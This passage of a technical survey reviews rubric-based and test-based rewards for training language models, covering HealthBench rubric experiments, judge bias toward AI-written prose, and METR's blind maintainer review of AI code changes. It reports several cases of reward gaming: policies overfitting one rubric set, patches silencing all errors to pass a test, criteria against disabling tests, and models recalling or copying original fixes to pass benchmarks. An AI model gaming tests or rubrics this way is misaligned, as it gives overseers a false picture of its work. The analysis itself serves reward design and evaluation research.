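In another experiment, the researchers compared physicians' rubrics with model-written ones by training on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
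|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall score from a judge | 23.9% |
| Overall score from a judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Expert answers were much more useful as a source of criteria than as examples to imitate. The paper's claim that even its weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" scoring against a reference answer is too strong, since the difference is 0.3 points. Model-written rubrics scored 1.1 points higher than the physicians', but that also means little. What appears to be the same model-written set-up scored 37.2% in another of the paper's tests, so results can differ by more than a point from one run to the next.

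Rubrics also made small judge models more useful. The researchers took physician-approved answers to HealthBench questions, made altered versions, and asked judges of different sizes to score both. Judges of every size gave the approved answer the higher score more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved the most. Small judges are useful for long outputs because running a large judge over thousands of reports is expensive.

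### What to put in a criterion

Developers can use one fixed rubric for every request, write a new rubric for each request, or keep revising the rubrics as the model changes during training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes examples of all three. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed rubric, with criteria such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics for individual questions because it missed what each question required.

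A criterion can be scored yes or no, or on a scale. Yes-or-no scores are easy to add up but coarse, as Shan and Shao note, and written descriptions of several levels are a compromise. A yes-or-no criterion such as "Discusses the legal risks" gives a single sentence the same credit as a careful chapter, so graded levels seem better suited to reports.

Rubric guidelines usually ask for each criterion to test one thing. A prompt in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *Chasing the Tail* (2025) tells the model writing the rubric to split most criteria that contain the word "and". Mehta and colleagues warn that splitting criteria this literally gives partial credit to confident wrong answers. In the bicarbonate example, an expert could split the recommendation into three criteria: "states a dose", "specifies the first four hours" and "recommends about 150". An answer that recommended the dangerous 780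 over four hours would then meet two of the three. Mehta and colleagues recommend the smallest unit that is still meaningful, which here is the correct dose and period together.

Penalty criteria need especially careful wording. Gunjal and colleagues phrase them positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so that a yes always earns credit. But one penalty criterion in the published rubric for the bicarbonate question describes the fault itself, which is failing to mention the risks of rapid correction. If a judge took this literally and the program scored it like the other criteria, an answer would gain credit for leaving out the warning. In one of the paper's tests, removing all the penalty criteria left the score at 37.2%. The researchers suggest that models struggle to predict which errors matter, but confused wording may also have contributed.

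Mehta and colleagues' procedure would probably catch such mistakes. The person who writes a criterion grades a response by hand and checks that the judge model gives the same verdict. The writer then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's does too. One criterion asked a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged the phrase "his heart". The writer fixed this by defining alliteration more precisely. For a long report, the writer should also move the relevant passage to different places, since a judge that finds it on page 2 may miss it on page 30.

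### Weights and vetoes

The worked example depends entirely on its weights, but there is little evidence on how to set them. Gunjal and colleagues assigned 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to penalties. Removing these labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. In their best method, the judge read the whole rubric with its importance labels and gave a single score from 1 to 10, instead of adding up weights. This lets the judge treat a dangerous error as decisive, but the developer can no longer see how much each criterion contributed.

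Mehta and colleagues separate required criteria from bonuses and penalties:

$$r=\bar{s}_{\text{required}}+\alpha\,\bar{s}_{\text{bonus}}-\beta\,\bar{v}_{\text{penalty}}$$

The first two averages are the shares of required and bonus criteria that the output meets, and the last is the share of penalty criteria that it violates. If the recommendation in the worked example is required and the extra detail is a bonus, the short answer scores 1 and the long one 1 + α − β. The false claim therefore makes the long answer score lower whenever β is larger than α, even if the expert adds fifty more bonus criteria, because the formula averages them. But it averages the penalties too, so with ten penalty criteria, one violation subtracts only a tenth of β, and β would have to be more than ten times α for the long answer to score lower. Mehta and colleagues didn't test these choices in their instruction-following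 experiment, because they made every criterion required.

A veto is stricter, because it sets the score to zero if the output has a particular fault. With a veto on the false claim, the short answer would keep its 9/14 and the long one would score zero. Vetoes suit faults that make an output useless, such as recommending a lethal dose. They are risky for common faults, because if every report in a group scores zero, GRPO has no score differences to learn from.

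Vetoes also magnify the judge's errors. If a rubric has ten vetoes and the judge wrongly applies each to 5% of sound reports, independently of the others, it will give zero to about 40% of sound reports. A cap is milder because an output with the fault can still earn points, up to a set limit.

### The case for expert authors

Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which sells expert-written training data, including rubrics, so the company benefits if developers believe that experts should write rubrics. They argue that experts understand the purpose of a request. In their example, a user fluently summarises an economics article in Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish. A rubric based on the literal request would reward vocabulary lists for beginners. Surge's rubric writers therefore read several responses and restate the user's purpose in their own words before writing any criteria.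 A second expert reviews each rubric, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements.

The company's training set has 1,000 requests for things such as business documents and schedules with many constraints, and each request has 10 to 40 criteria. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 of them. On the rest, the share of criteria that the model met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, close to the 73.9% met by a Qwen model about 60 times larger without this training. The trained model also improved on two tests by other organisations, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. These results come from a single training run.

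These results show that training on Surge's rubrics works, but not that experts had to write them, because the researchers didn't train a second model on model-written rubrics for the same requests. Their main evidence on that question is another group's benchmark, where the same judge was roughly 27 points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones. However, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI found almost no difference between models trained on the two kinds of rubric. Scale AI, like Surge, sells training data, so this finding doesn't obviously serve its interests.

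The two findings are compatible, because the successful model-written rubrics drew on reference answers. Without reference answers, the HealthBench score fell to 32.0%, 2.8 points below the score from training on the physicians' rubrics. Expert knowledge seems to help, but an expert can supply it as a good answer and let a model derive the criteria from it.

That is more convenient for short medical answers than for long outputs. Professionals took seven hours on average to complete a GDPval task, so 10,000 expert hours would produce about 1,400 reference deliverables. Writing twenty criteria would usually take much less time than writing the report they describe. An expert could also correct a model's draft rubric, although they may then overlook what the model left out, as labellers did with other kinds of help.

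### Telling excellent outputs from good ones

As a policy improves, most of its outputs meet the obvious criteria and their scores begin to tie. Zhang and colleagues argue that accuracy among the best outputs is what matters most for training. Because the ideal policy weights outputs by $e^{r/\beta}$, the highest-scoring ones count most. (Here β is the strength of the KL penalty, not the weight on penalty criteria.) If true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rewards have the same spread, the trained policy's average quality is a weighted average:

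$$\bar q=\int_0^1 w(s)\,q(s)\,ds,\qquad w(s)=\frac{e^{s/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt}$$

In this formula, *q(s)* is the true quality of an output with reward *s*, and *w(s)* is the weight given to outputs with that reward. With β at 0.1, a perfect reward gives an average quality of 0.90. Reversing the reward's ranking of the worse half of outputs leaves the average at 0.90, while reversing its ranking of the better half lowers the average to 0.60. Real training doesn't reach the ideal policy, but the difference is large enough that it probably matters in practice.

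To make rubrics better at distinguishing between strong responses, the researchers collected strong responses to each request, scored them with the current rubric and took the top two. They then asked GPT-4.1 to identify what distinguished the two and revise the rubric accordingly. In one case, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that only one of them met, which required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

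Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on rubrics from different versions of this procedure. The win rates are against Qwen3-8B, the finished model that Alibaba made from the same base.

| Rubric | Health win rate | HealthBench score | Finance win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the request alone | 21.7% | 30.0% | 37.2% |
| Revised on one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 29.1% | 39.1% |
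| Revised on one pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 31.6% | 42.2% |
| Revised on four pairs from the stronger model | 31.4% | 33.5% | 48.9% |
| Revised on four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 35.1% | 49.6% |

As intended, the revisions helped most on pairs of strong responses, where the rubrics' agreement with the judge that decided the win rates rose from 40.3% to between 47.9% and 49.2% with four revisions. On pairs of weaker responses, agreement rose only from 66.2% to between 68.9% and 69.8%. The researchers counted ties as errors, so the figures below 50% don't mean that the rubrics did worse than guessing.

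GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the responses to produce the win rates. The researchers used the same model for both to remove differences in preference between rubric writer and judge, but the win rates therefore measure agreement with GPT-4.1, not with people. The HealthBench scores use physicians' criteria, so the five-point rise there is better evidence of a real improvement.

Experts could follow the same procedure with reports. If an expert compares two good reports and writes down why one is better, the developer gets both a preference label and a criterion for scoring every later report for that request.

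### Judge models' preference for AI-written prose

Better criteria won't help if the judge misjudges the writing itself. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from computer-science papers. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol to write the missing section from the rest of the paper, at about the original length. The same two models then compared the new sections with the originals, seeing each pair in both orders without being told which was which.

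The judges preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. Rubrics made this worse, and when GPT-5.6 designed the instructions for generating each section's rubric, the AI-written version scored higher every time. Those rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. The AI-written sections met most of the criteria by packing in material from the whole paper, much of which the original authors had left for other sections. The models' advantage in this test came largely from criteria that rewarded a section for including material, regardless of whether it belonged there.

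The researchers assumed that the originals were better and looked for rubrics that would score them higher. They started with general instructions for writing rubrics. A model followed these to produce four to six weighted criteria for each missing section, and a judge scored the original and an AI-written version from 0 to 10 on each criterion. A second model, Kimi K2.6, then used the scores and the judge's brief reasons to rewrite the instructions, aiming to widen the gap in favour of the original. Kimi could not see the texts, which made it harder for it to exploit superficial signs of human authorship.

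They ran seven rounds on 52 sections from 13 papers, holding out 5 of the papers for validation. On those five, the average score of the original expert-written sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, still only half the available points, while the average for sections by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The rubrics reversed the order mainly by lowering the model's scores.

The best instructions gave the most weight to keeping each section within its proper scope. One minor detail that belonged elsewhere capped the score for that criterion at 5 out of 10, and a large dump of results capped it at 2. A section kept its full score if its length was between 88% and 115% of the target, and the score fell to zero over the next 20%. Without a length limit, models had written sections two or three times as long as the originals and scored higher for it.

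### Training a writer on the revised rubrics

Li and colleagues used these rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B on 2,244 sections from 561 papers, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. After the first round of training, they built new rubrics aimed at the trained model's remaining faults and trained on both sets. They used a third set only for testing. GPT-5.6 judged the final tests on a scale where the original sections score 10.

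| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds of training | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

One round of training raised the policy's score on the first set of rubrics above that of the published sections, but sharply lowered its score on the second set and left its score on the third unchanged. The policy had learned to satisfy the first set rather than to write better in general. The second round raised its score on the unseen third set from 8.4 to 9.6, matching Claude Opus 5.5.

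The researchers had optimised the second set of rubrics to separate expert writing from their own policy's writing, but seven of the nine untrained models in the test outscored the experts on them. Such a target can therefore be narrow, because rubrics that favour experts over one model may still rank other models higher.

The researchers themselves also compared the trained model with the original Qwen3.5-27B, without knowing which model had written each text. They preferred the trained model's sections for their own papers by 16 to 2. When they tried the method on fiction, where the model continued novels by Nobel and Pulitzer prize-winners for about 300 words, they preferred the trained version by 19 to 1.

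The margins are large, but the samples are very small. If the comparisons were independent, 16 wins out of 18 would be consistent with a true preference rate from about 65% to 99%. The judges had also designed the method, so they knew which faults it was meant to remove, and their main complaint about the untrained model's paper sections was one that the rubrics penalise. Neither comparison included the human originals or a model trained on ordinary rubrics, so the results show that the trained model beat its starting point, but not that aligning the rubrics with experts was the reason.

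On the story rubrics, the model's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2. The best of the other models, Claude Opus 5, scored 6.8, but none of them had trained on those rubrics. The trained model's average sentence also grew from 13 words to 27, while the novelists averaged 17. The rubric scores did not reflect this change in style. Adding a second reward brought the average down to 20 words without lowering the rubric score. A program computed this reward by comparing twelve features of the model's text, such as sentence length and punctuation, with those of the human passage.

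The method did much worse on Wikipedia, where the model had to write a section of a highly rated article. Its score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 without this training. Li and colleagues mainly blame the judge they used in training, which they consider too weak to tell expert and model writing apart in this domain. Another likely reason is that the model received only the article's title and the section heading, so it had to know the facts already. Rewarding correct facts doesn't help the model learn ones it never produces.

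### Is expert writing better writing?

The Meta method avoids expert labelling by counting the expert's text as the winner in every training pair, although no reader has compared the two. This gives the developer a standard that doesn't depend on a judge model's preferences. The method can also use existing reports and books, which is attractive because reading new ones is so expensive.

Li and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that their rubrics measure quality. They grouped human-written papers by how well written they were and compared them with sections by GPT-5.6. The best papers scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6, the middle group 0.95 higher and the worst 0.37 higher. The groups rank in the expected order, but even the worst one beat GPT-5.6. Either GPT-5.6 writes worse than that group, or the rubrics partly reward writing that doesn't resemble a model's.

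The ratings probably came from a language model, since Muse Spark 1.1 had chosen the 13 papers for developing the rubrics as the highest-rated of 400. So for papers, "expert" probably meant published and well rated by a model, even though the project began by showing that other language models were poor judges of such writing. The credentials for novels and Wikipedia articles came from people, but a prize for an author or a whole book doesn't show that every 300-word passage is better than what a model would write in its place.

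Experts don't always prefer another expert's work to a model's. In GDPval, they judged nearly half of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables at least as good as a human professional's. A developer who always labelled the human deliverable as better would have been wrong in all of those cases, and would be wrong more often with newer models. A rubric optimised on these mislabelled pairs can match the labels only by rewarding something other than quality that distinguishes human work from model work.

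Some of the learned rules for abstracts may distinguish these 13 papers from Muse Spark's versions without making an abstract more useful to readers. They forbid describing methods or giving any exact result, yet many good abstracts name the method and give the main numerical result.

It is also unclear how much the judges' original preference harms training. GRPO compares the policy's outputs only with each other, never with the published section. A judge that prefers AI-written sections to human ones will therefore damage the policy only if it also favours the policy outputs with more of the faults found in AI-written sections. The ordinary rubrics probably favoured such outputs, since they rewarded extra coverage, but only a blind comparison with a model trained on those rubrics could confirm this.

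A developer can reasonably use authorship to find candidate pairs, provided that independent experts then compare a sample of them blind and the developer discards the kinds of pair in which the expert's text doesn't reliably win. The developer should also test the finished rubric on pairs that experts have already ranked and that have the same kind of author, such as two human reports or two AI-written ones. A rubric that only distinguishes human writing from AI writing will do no better than chance on these pairs.

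## Grading a code change

Code is easier to reward than prose because a program can run it. Coding agents are language models that can search, run and edit a project's files, and developers train them mostly with rewards from tests. But a change that passes its tests still has to satisfy the project's maintainers, who decide what enters the code and have to work with it afterwards. Maintainers would reject many changes that pass the tests, and the tests also fail some correct changes.

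### What tests check and what maintainers weigh

Many of the studies use SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a person has already resolved. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a patch succeeds only if it passes all of the hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already pass and must keep passing, so that the patch doesn't break anything they cover.

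Suppose a function crashes when it receives an empty list. One patch handles empty lists properly, while another makes the program ignore every error in that function. Both patches stop the crash and pass a test for it, but the second will also hide unrelated faults. A maintainer who read the patch would probably notice this at once. Maintainers may also object if a patch duplicates an existing function, breaks the project's conventions or rewrites code unnecessarily.

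In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners about AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Respondents were willing to review one if it had a limited scope, a rationale that fitted the project and evidence beyond the automatic checks. They also wanted a contributor who would answer questions and someone who would maintain the code after it was merged. The researchers distinguish correctness from what they call reviewability, because a correct change can still be hard to review if it arrives without an explanation or should have been split into smaller changes.

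The list records what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do. Even so, it suggests a limit on any reward for code, because a score for the patch and its description can cover scope, rationale and evidence, but not whether anyone will maintain the code next year.

### METR's blind review

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with maintainers' decisions. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that software engineers had screened for OpenAI. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool).

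They reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 issues. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. By METR's counts, 265 of the changes had passed the tests, and the other 31 had failed and were used to check the tests themselves.

The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they do in real reviews, and were not told whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted the change or requested revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to something they could merge. The projects' usual automatic checks were not available for the old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed tests. METR also made two decisions that favoured the agents. It removed stray debugging files, and it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests because the agents had not been instructed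 to write any.

As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. But on average they judged the changes to be 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way there. METR concludes that the last details of a review involve some subjective judgement.

Because maintainers reject so much good human work, a raw acceptance rate would make the agents look worse than they are. METR therefore divides every rate by the human one. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is

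$$\frac{34\%}{68\%}=50\%$$

which means that they accept its changes half as often as human changes that the projects had merged. In the main analysis, a change that failed the tests counted as a rejection.

The table gives the test pass rate minus the maintainers' acceptance rate, averaged over the models, and how much that gap grew per year from older to newer models. Standard errors are in brackets.

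| Analysis | Gap, in points | Growth of the gap, in points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main result, adjusted by the human baseline | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Without the adjustment | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Only scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Only Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |

The adjusted gap of 24 points is large compared with its error and appears in all three projects. Together with the unadjusted gap, it implies that maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the AI changes that had passed the tests. METR got similar results when it counted any change that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable as acceptable, so disputes over finishing touches don't explain the whole gap.

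The evidence on the trend is much weaker. In the main analysis, acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference is significant only at the 10% level. With the leading models alone, it is smaller and not statistically significant, and in scikit-learn it is reversed. METR calls the evidence suggestive, which seems right for a trend based on five models.

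### Why maintainers rejected changes

Maintainers who rejected a change chose between three main reasons: it didn't properly resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without properly resolving the issue. Maintainers accepted barely more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were less serious, because it more often passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

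A single acceptance rate would have hidden that progress. The reasons also matter to anyone designing a reward, because they call for different remedies. A developer can address functional failures with better tests, but more tests won't make code less verbose.

METR doesn't claim the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise a change after a review. METR also expects better prompting to fix many of the problems. The study used one set of tools for running the agents, and its newest model dates from late 2025.

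AI changes do better in some ordinary projects. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) examined 438 AI-written proposals to restructure code without changing what it does. Projects merged 322 of them, or 73.5%. This doesn't contradict METR's result, because restructuring may be easier to get accepted than a bug fix, and people may have corrected or discarded weak changes before anyone counted them. Merging also doesn't prove quality. Among the merged proposals, 129 introduced new warnings from Pylint, which checks Python code for errors and poor style, and 27 introduced new warnings from Bandit, a security checker. Most of the new warnings were minor, and many of the changes removed other warnings, but a developer who used merging as the reward would have rewarded all of these changes.

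### How much the human baseline corrects

Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers are as likely to turn down a good AI change as a good human one, and that they never accept a bad one. If they do accept some, the division gives too high a score. Let *a* be the share of AI changes that maintainers accept, *s* the share of good changes they accept, and *f* the share of bad changes they accept. The share of AI changes that are actually good is then

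$$g=\frac{a-f}{s-f}$$

If *a* is 34%, *s* is 68% and *f* is zero, the result is METR's 50%. If maintainers instead accept 10% of bad changes, the result is 41%. METR's controls included no changes known to be bad, so METR couldn't estimate *f*.

The baseline is also imprecise because it is based on only 47 changes. Its 95% interval is about 54% to 80%, so an unadjusted rate of 34% could mean an adjusted rate anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR says its error bars don't include this uncertainty. The 24-point gap would remain across most of that range, but small differences between models may not.

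The human changes also had the advantage of being final versions, which may have been revised several times in response to comments, and the maintainers might have recognised some of them. A fairer control for a model with one attempt would be the version a person first submitted for review. Public projects usually keep those versions.

If a developer trained a reward model on single verdicts like these, about a third of the human changes that the projects had merged would be labelled bad.

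### Changes of 17, 107 and 500 lines

The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average. At the 400 lines an hour assumed earlier, a maintainer would read that in under three minutes, but would also have to know the surrounding code. A 500-line change would take an hour and a quarter to read.

METR had studied changes of that size in 2025, when the human reference versions averaged over 500 lines. Comparing the two studies wouldn't show how acceptance depends on length, because too many other things differed. The 2025 study covered 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the code, without the blind procedure or the human baseline. The tasks were also much harder. METR says the results are not strictly comparable.

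A proper test of length would have the same maintainers review small and large AI-written changes from the same projects, with human-written changes of each size as controls. The controls are essential because maintainers may also reject human work more often when it is longer.

SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, lies between the two. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the benchmark's reference solutions average 107 lines across about four files. Its designers kept vague issues that other benchmarks discard and had people add the missing requirements. It still decides success by tests alone, so the quality of those tests matters more as the changes grow.

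### Tests that reject correct work

METR assumed that tests never fail a change that a maintainer would accept. It checked this on the 31 failed changes, which covered 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests rejected valid work. OpenAI looked for the same fault in harder problems and found much more of it.

Its engineers took 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that o3, an OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. In 59.4% of the problems, the tests or the description had a serious flaw, as OpenAI reported in February 2026:

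- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of the solution that the issue didn't specify. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the issue, so a working solution that used another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the problem description didn't specify. One original fix had resolved three issues in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three, but the agent received the description of only one.
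- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI had chosen problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, about 16% of the 500. This is compatible with METR's one case in 27, because a flawed test does harm only when someone submits a good change that it rejects. METR also looked at only three projects, and 27 issues are too few to rule out a rate several times higher.

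Agents cannot see the tests, so the surest way to pass an over-specific one is to know the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. On one task, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the issue did not, and roughly which software version had introduced it. Training on such a test would reward recall. If none of the policy's attempts includes the required name, they all score zero and GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. If the policy recalls the name in one attempt, training reinforces that attempt over others that may be just as good.

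OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited that as well. In the audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%). The other 445 tasks did not get the same scrutiny, so some of them may be broken too. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

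Flaws such as over-strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions made good work fail. Tests that covered too little of the request let bad work pass. Engineers identified this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents' review put the figure at 4.1%. Automatic review may easily overlook an incomplete fix that passes the tests, because it looks like a success.

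A model can sometimes pass a broken task. The highest pass rate OpenAI gives for SWE-Bench Pro is 80.3%. Even if the model with that score solved every sound task, it must also have passed between 28% and 42% of the broken ones, depending on which count of broken tasks is right. Weak tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of the original fix could explain this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports one person's separate audit of the whole set, which classed 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable, a narrower category than broken.

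Scale Labs released SWE-Bench Pro V2 on 22 September 2026, presenting it as a cleaner leaderboard that is harder to game. The company accepts that benchmarks built from GitHub issues have real limitations, but prefers to keep revising this one rather than retire it. Scores on V2 and the original should not be combined into one series unless someone has run the same models on both.

Tests can wrongly fail good changes and wrongly pass bad ones. These errors can cancel out in a benchmark's average, but not in training, where each change is rewarded according to its own test result. Suppose that 50 of 100 changes are good, and the tests fail ten good ones and pass ten bad ones. The pass rate is still the correct 50%, but 20 of the 100 rewards are wrong.

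### Reward models for several kinds of quality

One way to reward more than passing tests is to train a reward model on comparisons of code. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) add a practical reason in *Themis*, which is that tests need code that runs on its own, and most real code depends on other software. A language model can write missing tests, but these are often brittle or wrong, and generating them for a whole repository is difficult.

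Paul and colleagues first tested existing reward models and found them weak on anything except whether code works. They then collected more than 350,000 pairs of code samples and trained models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters to score five qualities:

- correct behaviour
- speed
- use of memory
- readability and ease of maintenance
- security

The user states in words which criteria to score. A developer can then see that a change improved speed but reduced readability, which a single preference score would hide. The researchers report that training on several criteria was important for reliable scores, and that the criteria need not interfere with one another. Someone still has to decide how much speed is worth a loss of readability, just as someone has to set the weights in an expert's rubric.

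The team mined preferences from merged GitHub commits (saved changes) that each affected only one file. People have already made these changes, so nobody has to be paid to label them. But a reward model trained on single files has little chance to learn when a change duplicates a function elsewhere in the project or breaks the project's conventions, which are problems a maintainer would recognize but a test doesn't check for.

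Merging also doesn't reliably show that a commit improved a particular quality. Almukhtar and colleagues ran a quality classifier on 747 AI-written commits from their restructuring proposals, and it found that 14.9% improved maintainability and 9.5% improved modularity. Many of the commits only renamed things or tidied up, and the classifier makes mistakes. Still, anyone who mined such commits and assumed that each new version was easier to maintain would mislabel many pairs. Anyone building pairs this way needs to establish which quality each commit improved, and experts should check a sample.

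### Rubrics written from the repository

*Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) follows a maintainer's procedure more closely. An agent receives the issue, explores the repository, and writes a rubric of yes-or-no criteria under four headings. The criteria cover whether the patch edits the right files and no others, meets the requirements in the issue, avoids cheating such as disabling tests, and will run without errors. A separate judge model then scores each patch against the rubric without running any code. Writing the rubric requires a strong model, but a small model can apply it nearly as well as a large one.

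The researchers tested the rubrics on SWE-bench Verified. Two open models from Alibaba each wrote 16 patches per problem. The researchers used the rubric to pick one, then used the hidden tests to check whether it was correct. The table compares the rubrics with a patch classifier, the best of the simpler alternatives.

| Model that wrote the patches | Chosen by patch classifier | Chosen by rubric |
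|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 50.2% | 54.2% |

Reading the repository accounted for much of the benefit on Qwen3-32B. When the same model wrote rubrics from the issue alone, the result fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points for the other model. Across all patches, the rubric's scores agreed closely with the tests. About 89% of the time, a randomly chosen passing patch scored higher than a randomly chosen failing one.

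Agreement with tests is only limited evidence that a rubric is useful, since a developer could run the tests instead. The more useful cases are patches that passed the tests but got a low score from the rubric. Raghavendra and colleagues judged the rubric's complaints substantive in 54% of these cases. Typical complaints were that the patch hid a symptom without fixing the cause, or ignored an unusual input that the tests didn't cover. In the other 46%, the complaints were of little use. Some rubrics accepted only one particular fix, as an over-specific test does.

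Used as a reward, such a rubric would catch real defects that tests miss, but it would also penalise nearly as many patches for poor reasons. These experiments used it only to choose among finished patches, where a bad criterion leads to one wrong choice. During training, the policy would have thousands of attempts to learn what the criterion rewards. It is also unclear how closely the scores match maintainers' decisions, because the reference standard was again SWE-bench's tests, with the flaws that OpenAI found. A developer could check this by scoring the 265 passing changes that METR's maintainers reviewed and seeing whether the rubric separates those they accepted from those they rejected.

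### Judge models and developers' preferences

Rubrics and direct comparisons both depend on a judge model, and judge models weigh the qualities of code differently from developers. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) collected about 500 developer choices in each of three settings: completing code as a developer types, answering programming questions in a chat, and editing a highlighted passage on instruction. Each developer had seen two outputs and picked one for their own work or question. The paper tested how well 13 judge models, all from 2025 or earlier, could predict these choices.

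The researchers tested the judges on every pair in both orders. The table gives the best result in each setting, counting only the pairs on which the judge chose the same output both times. Random choice would score 50%.

| Setting | Best judge | Accuracy on consistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Completions | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 | 67.4% |
| Edits | Skywork Critic | 56.1% |

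These figures overstate how well the judges did, because they omit every pair on which a judge's verdict changed when the order was swapped. When the researchers included those pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 55.6% on completions and Atla Selene 1 to 24.4% on chat. Two small reward models gave the same verdict in either order, but were mostly weaker in other respects.

Developers don't agree perfectly either. In a sample of 30 pairs per setting, the majority choice of a group of annotators matched the original developer's choice in 25 cases for completions, 21 for chat and 20 for edits. The samples are very small, but they suggest that nobody could predict these choices much more than about 70% to 80% of the time. The best judges fell well short of that on completions and edits.

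To find the reasons, Mittal and colleagues compiled a list of qualities on which the outputs differed, such as error handling and clarity. A model marked which output in each pair was better on each quality. The researchers then fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and another to each judge's, and compared the weights. Eight qualities had significantly different weights:

- In chat, judges preferred longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones and wanted answers that fitted their context.
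- In completions, judges gave too much weight to whether the code worked as intended and too little to whether it was explicit and clear.
- In edits, judges more often discounted clarity.

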